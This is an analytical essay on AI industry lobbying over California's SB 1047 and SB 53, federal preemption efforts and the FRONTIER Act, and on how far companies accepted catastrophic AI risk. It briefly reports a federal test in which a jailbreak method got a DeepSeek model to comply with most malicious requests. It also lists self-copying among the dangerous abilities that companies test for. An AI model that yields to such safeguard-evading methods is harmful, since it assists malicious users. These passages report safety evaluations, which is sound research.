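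OpenAI and Meta praised California's AI transparency law after Newsom signed it. An OpenAI spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the law was "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", if California implemented it correctly. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Meta calling it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. A company risks little by praising a law that has already been signed, but neither company repeated OpenAI's 2024 position that only Washington should regulate frontier models.

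Neither Google nor Microsoft is on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents of SB 53, and neither seems to have made a public statement about the bill. Google had registered as "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047, and the change suggests that the contents of the 2024 bill mattered to it, not only the fact that a state was writing it. SB 53 would also have required less new work from Google than from a company starting from nothing. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented the bill as turning voluntary commitments by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, and Anthropic told the committee that Google DeepMind and Microsoft already had safety frameworks like its own.

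Less generously, Google may simply have left the opposition to its trade groups again. It belonged to Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, which both opposed SB 53 outright. Microsoft may also have belonged to an opposing group. The committee's list of opponents includes a "Business Software Association", which is probably BSA, and BSA named Microsoft as a member in April 2024. Microsoft stayed out of the public argument over both bills, so its silence on SB 53 is very weak evidence of how it viewed the difference between them.

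#### The trade associations

The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed SB 1047 as beyond repair, but it took the milder position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. The Chamber and a coalition of technology associations held that position by the 16 July hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). TechNet and CCIA held the same position in September.

By then lawmakers had deleted the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the largest penalty. The associations welcomed these changes but also asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, less frequent reports on internal use, and a statement that developers are not responsible for models that others have substantially modified. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

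The associations also complained that SB 53 exempted small developers, arguing that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation can build a powerful and potentially risky model. A year earlier, opponents of SB 1047 had warned that it would crush start-ups. Rules could address both complaints if they were based on a model's capabilities and light enough for a small company to comply with. But a lawmaker who had raised the revenue threshold to protect small companies might well have felt that no threshold would satisfy the associations.

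In the parts of the joint letter that the committee reproduced, the associations argued about definitions, deadlines and fines, as lobbyists do when they expect a bill to pass. They did not argue that California should wait for Congress.

Their movement shows that the contents of the law mattered to them. It does not show that they would have accepted any state law. In February 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce had said that it was open to "reasonable safety frameworks that do not regulate the AI systems or models themselves". SB 53 came close to that, since it required companies to publish frameworks of their own design, and the Chamber still did not support it. (The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.)

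### A national law, or just no state laws?

In 2024 the companies said they wanted national rules rather than state ones. From 2025, federal politicians instead offered to remove state rules without replacing them.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years but imposed no federal safety duties on developers. The Financial Times reported in June, citing unnamed people, that lobbyists acting for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Google had already asked the White House in March for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, but it also wanted a national framework. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly said that banning state regulation would hold progress back, but he was not announcing company policy.

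The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. If the Financial Times was right, Google and Microsoft were willing to have state laws blocked before there was a national one. That fits badly with OpenAI's 2024 argument about expertise, because the ban would have stopped states from regulating catastrophic risk and given no federal agency the job. It fits much better with the argument about cost. A company might have hoped that a ban would push Congress to write national rules, but ten years without state laws would also have removed much of the pressure to do so.

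#### Executive Order 14365

Trump tried another route on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. The order, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. Under the usual understanding of American law, an act of Congress can override a state law, but an order to federal officials cannot do so by itself.

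The pressure on states may have had some effect anyway. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Musk's xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a less strict law based on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers, speaking for CCIA, whose members include Google, welcomed the urgency of the request. None of these measures gave developers a federal safety rule to follow. The executive order arguably made things worse for the companies that had asked for clarity in 2024, because they now had to obey state laws that might not survive the federal government's challenges.

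#### The FRONTIER Act

In the summer of 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, made a proposal much closer to what OpenAI had asked for. They first released a draft that would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. States would have kept their rules on how people use AI. The draft would have moved the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

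They introduced the safety part separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties as risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with the heaviest requirements on the largest developers. The act applies above 10^26 operations, the figure Wiener used in 2024. It is stricter than SB 53 in requiring independent audits, which were removed from SB 53 before it reached Newsom.

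Trahan's bill is a fair test of whether the industry objected to rules because they came from a state. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, Saxena reported. But when Trahan's office published praise for the bill from nine organisations, CCIA was not among them.

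The division of labour that Kwon proposed in 2024 has since won support from people with no stake in OpenAI. In November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association agreed that Washington should oversee risks of national and international scope, while states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate. At the December panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, also said that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to the three-year override. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", he said, and until Congress acted, he planned to bring back his own state bill on safety protocols.

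The November 2026 elections changed the likely terms of a federal law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers and that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. The original text barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her revision would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place.

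Schruers told the December panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies wanted one consistent standard across all 50 states. A federal floor would put federal agencies in charge of catastrophic risk and give developers binding federal standards, but it would not guarantee consistency, because California and New York could still go further. If a company opposed the bill because it wanted federal agencies to handle catastrophic risk, its only remaining objection would be the cost of complying with different state laws. So far, the three states with frontier laws have given it little basis for that objection.

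## Did the companies accept that AI could cause a catastrophe?

A company that asks federal agencies to manage catastrophic risk has admitted, at least on paper, that there is a risk to manage. People at Google and Microsoft had gone that far before Wiener introduced SB 1047. It is harder to say what the admission was worth, because a company can accept the danger to four different extents:

- naming the harm, which means agreeing that AI could contribute to mass deaths or damage on a similar scale;
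- treating the harm as near enough to act on now;
- taking on voluntary duties to prevent it, such as testing models for dangerous abilities;
- accepting enforceable duties, so that someone outside the company can penalise it or stop a release.

The cost rises steeply down the list. A signature is free and testing takes staff and time, but an enforceable duty might keep a company from selling a model that cost it $100 million to train. Companies do not have to take these steps in order, though. A company might test for a harm it considers remote, or accept a law that costs little to obey even if it doubts the danger altogether.

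### What Google and Microsoft had accepted by May 2024

#### Naming the harm

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose Action Fund later sponsored SB 1047, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. People who signed it agreed that the world should treat possible human extinction from AI as "a global priority", in the same way as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Marian Rogers Croak, a Google vice president who ran the company's centre for responsible AI.

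The signatories from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, held more senior positions within their own organization. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* names DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, among the leaders of top AI labs who signed. DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, also signed, according to Greenberg, who covered the statement for the news site Digit.

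These people signed as individuals, and the chief executives of Google and Microsoft, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, did not sign. The statement gave no probability, date or remedy. Still, extinction is far worse than the minimum SB 1047 set for a critical harm, so someone who takes that risk seriously can hardly call a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage far-fetched.

In June 2024, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited these signatures to support the case for the bill. They also noted that Hassabis had endorsed the Asilomar Principles, a 2017 set of guidelines for AI research. The staff summarised the principles as a call to recognise that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential". The California Legislature endorsed the principles in 2018.

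DeepMind's researchers had been more specific in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper written with colleagues at other organisations. It gave tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of an extreme impact, and proposed testing models for abilities that could lead to such harm. The damage figure is hundreds of times the one in SB 1047, so the bill would have covered smaller disasters than the paper's examples.

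#### Microsoft's proposal for licences

Microsoft went furthest in calling for enforceable duties in 2023. In its May blueprint, *Governing AI*, it asked governments to license the developers of "highly capable" models and the data centres that ran them. It also proposed "safety brakes" for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, and a "know your customer" rule borrowed from banking.

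Those proposals resemble parts of SB 1047, but they differ in detail:

| Subject | Microsoft's blueprint, May 2023 | SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A government licence for highly capable models | No licence; the developer judges the risk and files a statement of compliance |
| Before training | Notify the government of large training runs | Write and publish a safety protocol |
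| Before release | Tests by internal and outside experts | Tests by the developer, with a yearly outside audit from 2026 |
| Shutdown | Brakes on AI systems that control critical infrastructure | Ability to shut down any covered model under the developer's control |
| Cloud services | Licensed data centres, and checks on customers | Checks on customers who use enough computing to train a covered model |

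Microsoft had proposed licensing, which was stricter than SB 1047 on permission. A regulator can refuse a licence in advance, whereas California would have had to go to court to stop a release. The bill's shutdown rules were broader than Microsoft's because they covered any sufficiently large model, whatever people used it for.

In its blueprint, Microsoft discussed using the amount of computing used in training to choose which models to cover, and warned that this measure was imperfect and might not last. In September 2023 Brad Smith, the company's president, praised a licensing framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley when he testified to the Senate.

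A general proposal is much easier to support than a bill, because nobody has yet argued over its definitions or set its penalties. Microsoft would also have found licensing easier to handle than a small rival would. But the blueprint shows that in 2023 Microsoft didn't regard testing before release, shutdown controls or customer checks as unreasonable in themselves.

#### Google's preference for existing regulators

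Google was more reserved. Its May 2023 paper *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence* treated dangerous uses largely as a security problem and recommended new trade controls on AI software that might help hostile users. In June the company told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration that it preferred a "hub-and-spoke" system to a "Department of AI". Under the hub-and-spoke system, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would advise the regulators of each industry.

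That system would regulate AI according to its use, with banking regulators supervising it in banks and health regulators supervising it in hospitals. This works less well for a general-purpose model that helps someone make a pathogen at home, since that person isn't a customer of any regulated industry. Google accepted that governments should regulate AI, but in these papers it did not propose a binding duty to test the largest models for catastrophic abilities. Its objections to SB 1047 a year later were therefore a smaller change in position than Microsoft's neutrality.

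#### The voluntary duties

In July 2023 Google, Microsoft and five other companies promised the White House that internal and outside testers would look for dangerous abilities in models more powerful than any then on the market. These abilities included helping with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and copying themselves. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so they at least expected regulation to follow.

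At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

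This is close to the most contested rule in SB 1047, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. All six companies named above had agreed that such a model should not be released. But under the Seoul commitments each company decided for itself what risk was intolerable and whether its model had reached that level, whereas under SB 1047 a judge could have decided.

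Google DeepMind had published its own framework four days before the Seoul announcement. The *Frontier Safety Framework* defined "critical capability levels", meaning the point at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. They covered four areas:

1. autonomy;
2. biological security;
3. cybersecurity;
4. AI research itself.

DeepMind planned to test its models each time their effective computing power grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If a model approached a level before the safeguards were ready, DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or take other measures to keep the model from crossing it without them.

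DeepMind said these risks were beyond the reach of current models, but it aimed to have the framework fully working by early 2025. Wiener's bill applied to models that nobody had yet released, so it rested on much the same judgement, that the danger was not yet present but near enough to prepare for. Microsoft had promised a framework in Seoul but did not publish one until after the fight over the bill.

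### What the companies wrote about catastrophe in 2024

#### Google's "known risks and harms"

The best clue to Google's thinking about catastrophe during the fight comes from Korte and Gardiner's summary of Alice Friend's June letter. They reported her argument that the bill would not substantially address "known risks and harms". The phrase is the reporters', so "known" may not be Friend's word.

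People who work on AI policy often use "known" or "current" harms to mean fraud, deepfakes and biased hiring software, rather than dangers from future models. If Friend meant this, her claim was true, because SB 1047 left those harms to other laws. The claim would also have implied that lawmakers should deal with existing harms first, without denying that AI could cause a catastrophe.

But a risk can be known before it has hurt anyone. DeepMind had listed several such risks in its framework a month earlier, including biological attacks and cyberattacks. If Friend's phrase included those, her claim is hard to defend, because the bill was meant to address them. She would have had to argue that the required tests would not work or that the thresholds would cover the wrong models. Newsom later made the second argument in his veto message, and Friend may have made it too.

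The narrower meaning is more likely, mainly because it makes the sentence true. Google's position would then be awkward but not contradictory, since DeepMind was preparing for catastrophic risks while Google told lawmakers, in effect, that a bill about those risks missed the most important problems. The paraphrase is too short to support any stronger conclusion, least of all that Google thought the danger was imaginary.

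Microsoft's 2023 blueprint is still the best evidence of whether the company accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe. Microsoft's preference for a national law is broadly consistent with the blueprint, since licences for AI models would naturally come from a national agency.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

Jason Kwon conceded more to Wiener than the bill's other opponents did. In his August letter for OpenAI, he supported "the intent behind some of its provisions", especially the aim of developing and deploying frontier models safely. He treated the weapons risks as real when he argued for federal control.

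Kwon therefore named the harm and treated it as a present concern for the government. He was less clear about duties. He wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" Biden's executive order, which he said included a series of voluntary commitments. This confused the order with the voluntary commitments, which companies had made in July 2023, three months earlier. Nobody signs on to an executive order. Kwon also left out the order's compulsory reporting rule for the largest models, the one part that showed OpenAI already had an enforceable duty. Mentioning it would have helped his case that Washington was acting.

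Anthropic was the most explicit about timing. In an August letter to Newsom, Amodei said the bill addressed "real and serious concerns with catastrophic risk". He added that Anthropic's work with experts on biological defence and cybersecurity pointed to a potential for serious misuse "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". He still had reservations about the audits, the checks on cloud customers and the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions.

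Anthropic also went further than the others towards enforceable duties by proposing a safety-plan law in July. But it asked the state to leave the contents of those plans alone until a threat was imminent, so that best practice had time to develop. Anthropic also expected serious misuse in one to three years, and a timetable that short would leave companies less time to learn what worked.

#### "Theoretical" harms

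The trade groups were much more dismissive, especially in the last weeks before the veto. In a joint letter that NetChoice (2024) published, eight organisations told Newsom that the harms in the bill were "entirely theoretical". They argued that nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties, and that a recent academic study had concluded that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat.

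The study addresses a different question. A model can help a person who already wants to attack a water company without teaching itself anything, and such an attack could be a critical harm without threatening humanity's existence. According to Lovely, Wiener and two of the bill's sponsors told him that they were far more focused on catastrophes short of extinction. But the bill's supporters had contributed to this confusion. The committee's staff opened their June analysis with a letter from current and former AI company employees warning of "human extinction", then called the bill a strong framework for overseeing that danger.

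The absence of past catastrophes is a stronger argument because experiments available in early 2024 also suggested that existing models gave attackers little extra help. RAND, a research institute, had teams plan biological attacks with and without AI models and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and reported at most a mild improvement in their accuracy.

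These results concerned models below the bill's threshold, though, and a newer model soon produced less reassuring ones. On 12 September 2024, while Newsom was still considering the bill, OpenAI released o1-preview and rated it a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It judged that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had told Wiener that the federal government should handle such risks.

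Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress was harsher. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, he said that lawmakers were legislating on the basis of "science fiction fantasies" and that the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world. Google belonged to Chamber of Progress, and Google's own laboratory had published plans to test for several of these dangers about three months earlier. The association states that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions and that it does not speak for them, so O'Boyle's view is not evidence of Google's, although Google was willing to help fund the group that published it.

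Other groups were milder. The California Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that regulatory efforts to promote AI safety were "critical", although its coalition did not regard the threats as imminent. The software and consumer technology associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), praised work with the federal AI Safety Institute as a sensible way to make frontier models safer because, they said, the science of measuring the models' risks was still in its infancy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepted a role for government in reducing "potential risks" but did not mention catastrophe.

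In its August floor alert, published by CCIA (2024), the Chamber coalition referred to "speculative CBRN risks" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Yet the White House commitments it cited in its members' favour included testing models for these risks. A company can sensibly test for a risk it considers speculative, so this is not quite a contradiction. But lawmakers could hardly rely on the tests while treating the danger as too doubtful to justify a law.

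In the same alert, the coalition complained that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, which are mass attempts to trick people into giving up passwords or money. A phishing campaign would have counted only if it caused harm on the scale of the bill's other critical harms. The alert left out that condition, which made the bill sound like a law about everyday crime. That description is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the bill's harms were theoretical.

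### The letter from AI company staff

On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They also considered it feasible and appropriate for companies to test for such harms and put reasonable safeguards in place.

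The signatories accepted the danger to all four extents, including support for a law that California could enforce. Their comments on whether testing was feasible are the most useful, because the trade associations had argued that nobody yet knew how to measure these risks. Some signatories had worked at the companies that would have had to do the testing. Their opinion does not prove that the tests would have been reliable, but it is harder to claim that only people who had never built a model believed in them.

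The letter does not show what most AI researchers thought, because its signatories were self-selected and made up a small share of the companies' staff. Former employees also risked less by signing than current ones. The signatories could judge the technical work better than the legal risk that worried the companies' lawyers.

Former Google employees disagreed about the bill. LAist reported in August that Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher whose work underlies modern AI, supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it. Lovely noted that Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed Li's start-up. That gave her a possible conflict of interest, although her concern about open-weight models was common among academics.

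Hassabis had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the staff letter shows that some current and former DeepMind employees thought the same concern called for this law. Google's leadership never said that it agreed.

### Honest disagreement or cheap agreement?

Lovely called the response to SB 1047 a "mask-off moment". He argued that the companies had spent years warning about AI and asking for rules, then objected when a legislature wrote some. He also thought it very hard to claim that AI would matter as much as the industrial revolution while denying that it could enable a catastrophe. That argument works against the trade groups that called the danger fiction, but less well against Google, Microsoft or OpenAI, which had not denied it.

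A charitable explanation for those three is that they took the risk seriously but thought the bill was badly designed. Anthropic is the best evidence that an AI company can hold both views, since it predicted serious misuse within a few years and still asked Wiener to remove much of his bill. A company could also sincerely worry that a state might order the wrong tests. The bill had real drafting problems, and some of its supporters admitted them.

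The less charitable explanation is that accepting the risk commits a company to almost nothing if no enforceable duty comes with it. Accepting the risk may even help the company by making it look responsible and giving lawmakers a reason to wait. Lovely wrote that companies' compliance with their voluntary promises had been "less than perfect". Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, had told Vox in 2023 that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours".

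Wiener's argument for binding rules didn't depend on which of these explanations was right. In hearings he said that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years" or what pressure for profit they will face. A sincere promise can lapse when the person who made it leaves, which is a good reason to write it into law. But that doesn't settle how much the companies believed in 2024.

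The most direct evidence of a company's view is whether it named a binding rule that it would accept. Anthropic did so in detail. Microsoft had proposed licensing in 2023, but did not publicly return to that plan when California proposed something milder. Google had not proposed a binding rule for frontier models, which is the main reason to doubt its acceptance of the risk more than Anthropic's.

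Microsoft's unpublished letter would be especially revealing because it could be compared with the company's blueprint. The letter would fit the charitable explanation if Microsoft asked Wiener to align his shutdown and customer rules with a future national system. It would be strong evidence for the other explanation if Microsoft asked him to delete rules it had recommended fifteen months earlier. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition called the customer checks "industry-killing", but that does not show that Microsoft agreed.

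We can also learn from how a company acts when its own objection no longer applies. For that reason, the federal FRONTIER Act is a better test of OpenAI than SB 1047 was, and Google's silence on SB 53 is a weak sign that it could accept a duty to follow a plan it designed itself.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the voluntary commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models went through rigorous checks. The delay was short, and a late report does not mean that Google skipped the tests. But nobody outside the company could have made it publish on time, whereas SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol before training began.

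## Was the 2025 competitiveness argument already present in 2024?

In March 2025 Google told the White House that AI policymakers had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and had often ignored the harm misguided regulation could do to the country. Parts of that argument had already appeared during the fight over SB 1047. Trade associations and venture capital firms warned that the bill would help other countries overtake the United States, and OpenAI named China. In the published extracts from their own lobbying, Google and Microsoft do not name a foreign rival.

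Counting mentions of China would not settle much, because people who want safety rules talk about winning too. When the Office of Senator Scott Wiener collected praise for SB 53 in 2025, it included a statement by Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Reed, who had been President Biden's deputy chief of staff, said that "for America to win the AI race" people needed to know that AI was safe. Four questions help to separate his argument from Google's:

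- Is the rival another state or another country?
- What does the writer concede about catastrophic risk, and how prominently?
- Does the writer claim that regulation costs more than the risk justifies?
- What does the writer want the government to do?

### Google and Microsoft in 2024

Google's best-known argument against the bill was that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. This was a claim about where companies choose to work, even though it compared California with other countries as well as other states. A start-up moving from San Jose to Austin would have supported it without any loss to the United States. In 2025, Google was worried about the country as a whole falling behind. Meta's 2024 objection was also about the state. The Markup quoted it as saying the bill would "deter AI innovation in California".

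Alice Friend weighed costs against benefits in her June letter, but as Korte and Gardiner summarised it, she was judging one bill, which she thought added too little safety to justify its costs. Her objection left open that a different rule could be worthwhile, as did Google's formal position of "oppose unless amended". By 2025, Google was criticising AI policy as a whole.

There is much less to compare for Microsoft. Its lobbyist said it was neutral and preferred a national law, but didn't mention a rival, a risk or a cost. A company might want a national law because it fears China or because it wants to avoid paperwork in several states, and the remark is consistent with either motive.

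The unquoted parts of both companies' letters might contain a warning about China. Journalists writing for Californians had good reason to quote the sentences about California. But a warning from Google that the bill would hand AI to China would also have made a good quotation, especially since other opponents were saying the same that summer. Its absence from the coverage is weak evidence that Friend did not make it.

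### OpenAI: competition as a reason to regulate

Jason Kwon referred to competition between countries throughout OpenAI's letter of 21 August, which is public in full. In the second paragraph, he supported federal regulation that "ensures that the U.S. maintains its lead in AI development". In the last, he wanted to preserve the competitive edge of both the country and California. He named China once, writing that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China".

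In that sentence Kwon used the rivalry to argue for federal regulation. He did not spell out how federal rules would help, but the letter suggests that a single set of rules would give developers more certainty than a patchwork, and that a country with its own rules would be better placed to lead the writing of global standards. He also mentioned an article in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested sharing American AI with allies and developing countries. All of this requires the federal government to do more than stop the states from regulating.

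OpenAI also gave catastrophic risk a prominent place. Kwon devotes the first section after his introduction to arguing that weapons risks should be left to federal agencies. A week before the letter, The Nation (2024), citing the New York Times, reported that OpenAI had already told Wiener that serious AI risks were national security issues.

Kwon never claimed that the danger was too small to justify the cost of regulation. He came closest in the section on America's technological lead. After predicting that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, he wrote, "Given those risks, we must protect America's AI edge". The risks he meant were the bill's effects on the economy. The letter mentions both catastrophic and economic risk, but Kwon did not weigh one against the other.

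### The allies' warnings about other countries

#### Investors

Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, raised competition from China near the start of his letter to Wiener on 2 August. He wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, which made this "the worst time" to burden the industry (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). According to Transformer, the firm also claimed on its campaign website that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development".

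Ramaswamy cited a New York Times article from the previous week to support his statement about Chinese progress. The statement was broadly right, as DeepSeek's success a few months later confirmed. But the bill would have helped China only if it had slowed American developers enough to matter, and the firm gave no estimate of the delay.

Ramaswamy also warned of losing developers to "other states and countries", including China. As evidence, he cited the American government's description of China as a "country of concern" and executive orders on Chinese access to Americans' data and on Chinese apps. Those orders show that Washington distrusted China, not that any Californian developer was considering moving there. Developers would also have faced safety rules in China, which since August 2023 had required companies offering generative AI to the public to pass security assessments and register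 their algorithms.

On the third question, whether the cost exceeds the risk, Andreessen Horowitz came closer than OpenAI to Google's later position. Ramaswamy wrote that the bill's benefits did not match its costs, because federal law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. But he did not claim that policymakers had exaggerated the danger, and he called protecting Californians' security "a laudable goal".

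The National Venture Capital Association, NVCA (2024), wrote to Buffy Wicks four days later. Its president, Bobby Franklin, warned that the bill could "undermine America's global leadership in AI" and that compliance costs would push developers to "other states or nations". Most of his letter was about California. The state's AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020, he wrote, and the state was short of money and depended on taxes on the resulting profits.

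Franklin's sentence about global leadership had already appeared word for word in a June letter to Wiener from ten members of think tanks and advocacy groups, which the International Center for Law & Economics published. That letter named no foreign country and did not mention global leadership again. The competitors it described were other American states that might attract start-ups. Franklin also attacked a test for "hazardous capabilities" from an early draft of the bill, so he was probably working from old material. "America's global leadership" had evidently become a stock phrase among the bill's opponents. Because the two letters share the sentence, they should not count as separate judgements about China.

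#### Trade associations

By the time the bill reached Newsom, the associations had turned foreign competition into an argument about safety. Ronak Daylami, who wrote to him on 6 September for the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its coalition, reasoned in three steps:

1. The bill would weaken California's AI companies.
2. Other countries could then "dominate the future of AI", and might not follow the rules that California imposed on its own developers.
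3. Californians would be less safe, because local companies would be less able to build defences against dangerous foreign models.

SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association made a similar case a week earlier. They told Newsom that the bill would weaken national security and direct users to "less safe foreign models".

This is a better argument than the one about developers fleeing to China, because users can switch models far more easily than companies can move abroad. The associations gave no evidence in 2024 that foreign models were less safe, but some appeared later. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for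 the American models. The centre belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, so its choice of comparisons deserves scrutiny, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The argument's other step, that users would switch to foreign models, is harder to defend. SB 1047 would have affected only the most expensive models, so ordinary users would still have had plenty of American ones. If Meta had stopped publishing very large open-weight models, businesses that wanted one would have been the most likely to switch.

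Although she saw no imminent threat, Daylami offered to support a California executive order or bill the following year, perhaps one based on the AI Safety Institute's standards. The coalition did not support SB 53 when it came.

NetChoice and its fellow signatories drew the sharpest contrast, dismissing the harms the bill targeted as theoretical but telling Newsom that the damage to California's innovation economy was "all too real". Their claim resembles Google's 2025 complaint more than anything in Google's published statements of 2024, although they were concerned with damage to one state. CCIA (2024) also raised competitiveness, saying that "countries and a wide range of companies compete on AI development". It asked for voluntary measures under the White House and federal standards bodies.

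Lofgren, a Democrat, shared the concern of businesses and Republicans about American competitiveness, and both OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her letter. Citing a Democratic member of Congress was more useful to a company opposing a Democratic senator's bill than citing a venture capitalist.

### What Google and Microsoft wrote in 2025

Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump ordered officials to draw up an AI Action Plan to sustain American dominance in the field. Google sent its proposals for the plan on 13 March.

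The company presented its proposals as part of a "global AI competition" in which it wanted America to keep its lead. It asked for more electricity and faster permits for data centres, federal money for research, wider use of AI by government agencies, and copyright exceptions that would let developers train models on published material. It also wanted a national framework, in place of state laws on frontier models, that would protect national security while allowing American innovation to thrive. The document therefore covered the catastrophic dangers that the company's own laboratory tested for, but only briefly and as a security matter.

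Google also wrote that the developer of a model often cannot see or control how other businesses use it, so responsibility should fall on whoever controls each step. The trade associations had made this point against SB 1047, and by 2025 Google was making it in its own name.

Microsoft's Brad Smith had published an essay, *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*, on 3 January. He wrote that Microsoft would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, more than half of it in the United States. He asked for public funding for basic research, a national effort to teach people to use AI, and support for exports. He presented China as the rival throughout, and warned that it was offering developing countries subsidised chips and data centres, as it had earlier offered them cheap telephone networks. Whichever country moved first, he argued, would be hard to displace. He added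 that the United States could not risk slowing its companies with "heavy-handed regulations".

In May, Smith made much the same argument to a Senate committee. He said the main factor deciding whether America or China won would be "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". He asked for faster permits, more electricians, research funding and workable export rules. Catastrophic risk hardly featured in either text, though in February Microsoft had published a framework for testing its own models for dangerous abilities.

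The table sets these texts beside the 2024 documents.

| Text | Rival | Catastrophic risk | Cost against risk | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 (press extracts) | No country named; California among the "least favorable jurisdictions" | "Known risks and harms", in a reporter's paraphrase | The bill would harm innovation and do little for safety | Amendments |
| Microsoft, 2024 (lobbyist's remark) | None named | Not mentioned | No claim | A national law |
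| OpenAI, August 2024 | "Countries like China" | Near the start, as a national security matter | Not weighed against each other | Federal rules for frontier models |
| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2024 | "In particular Chinese companies"; also other states | Existing law already covers it | Benefits do not match costs | A different bill |
| NVCA, August 2024 | "Other states or nations" | A shared goal, mentioned briefly | No "proportional safety benefits" | Consistency with federal policy |
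| SIIA and CTA, August 2024 | "Less safe foreign models" | "A critical issue", halfway through | The bill would reduce safety | A veto, and federal standards |
| California Chamber of Commerce, September 2024 | "Other countries" | Not "imminent" | Cannot afford to "hamstring developers" | A veto, and federal action |
| Google, March 2025 | Other countries, in a "global AI competition" | A small part, under national security | "Disproportionate attention to the risks" | Federal preemption, energy, copyright exceptions, easier exports |
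| Smith, January 2025 | China | Hardly mentioned | No room for "heavy-handed regulations" | Research, skills, exports |
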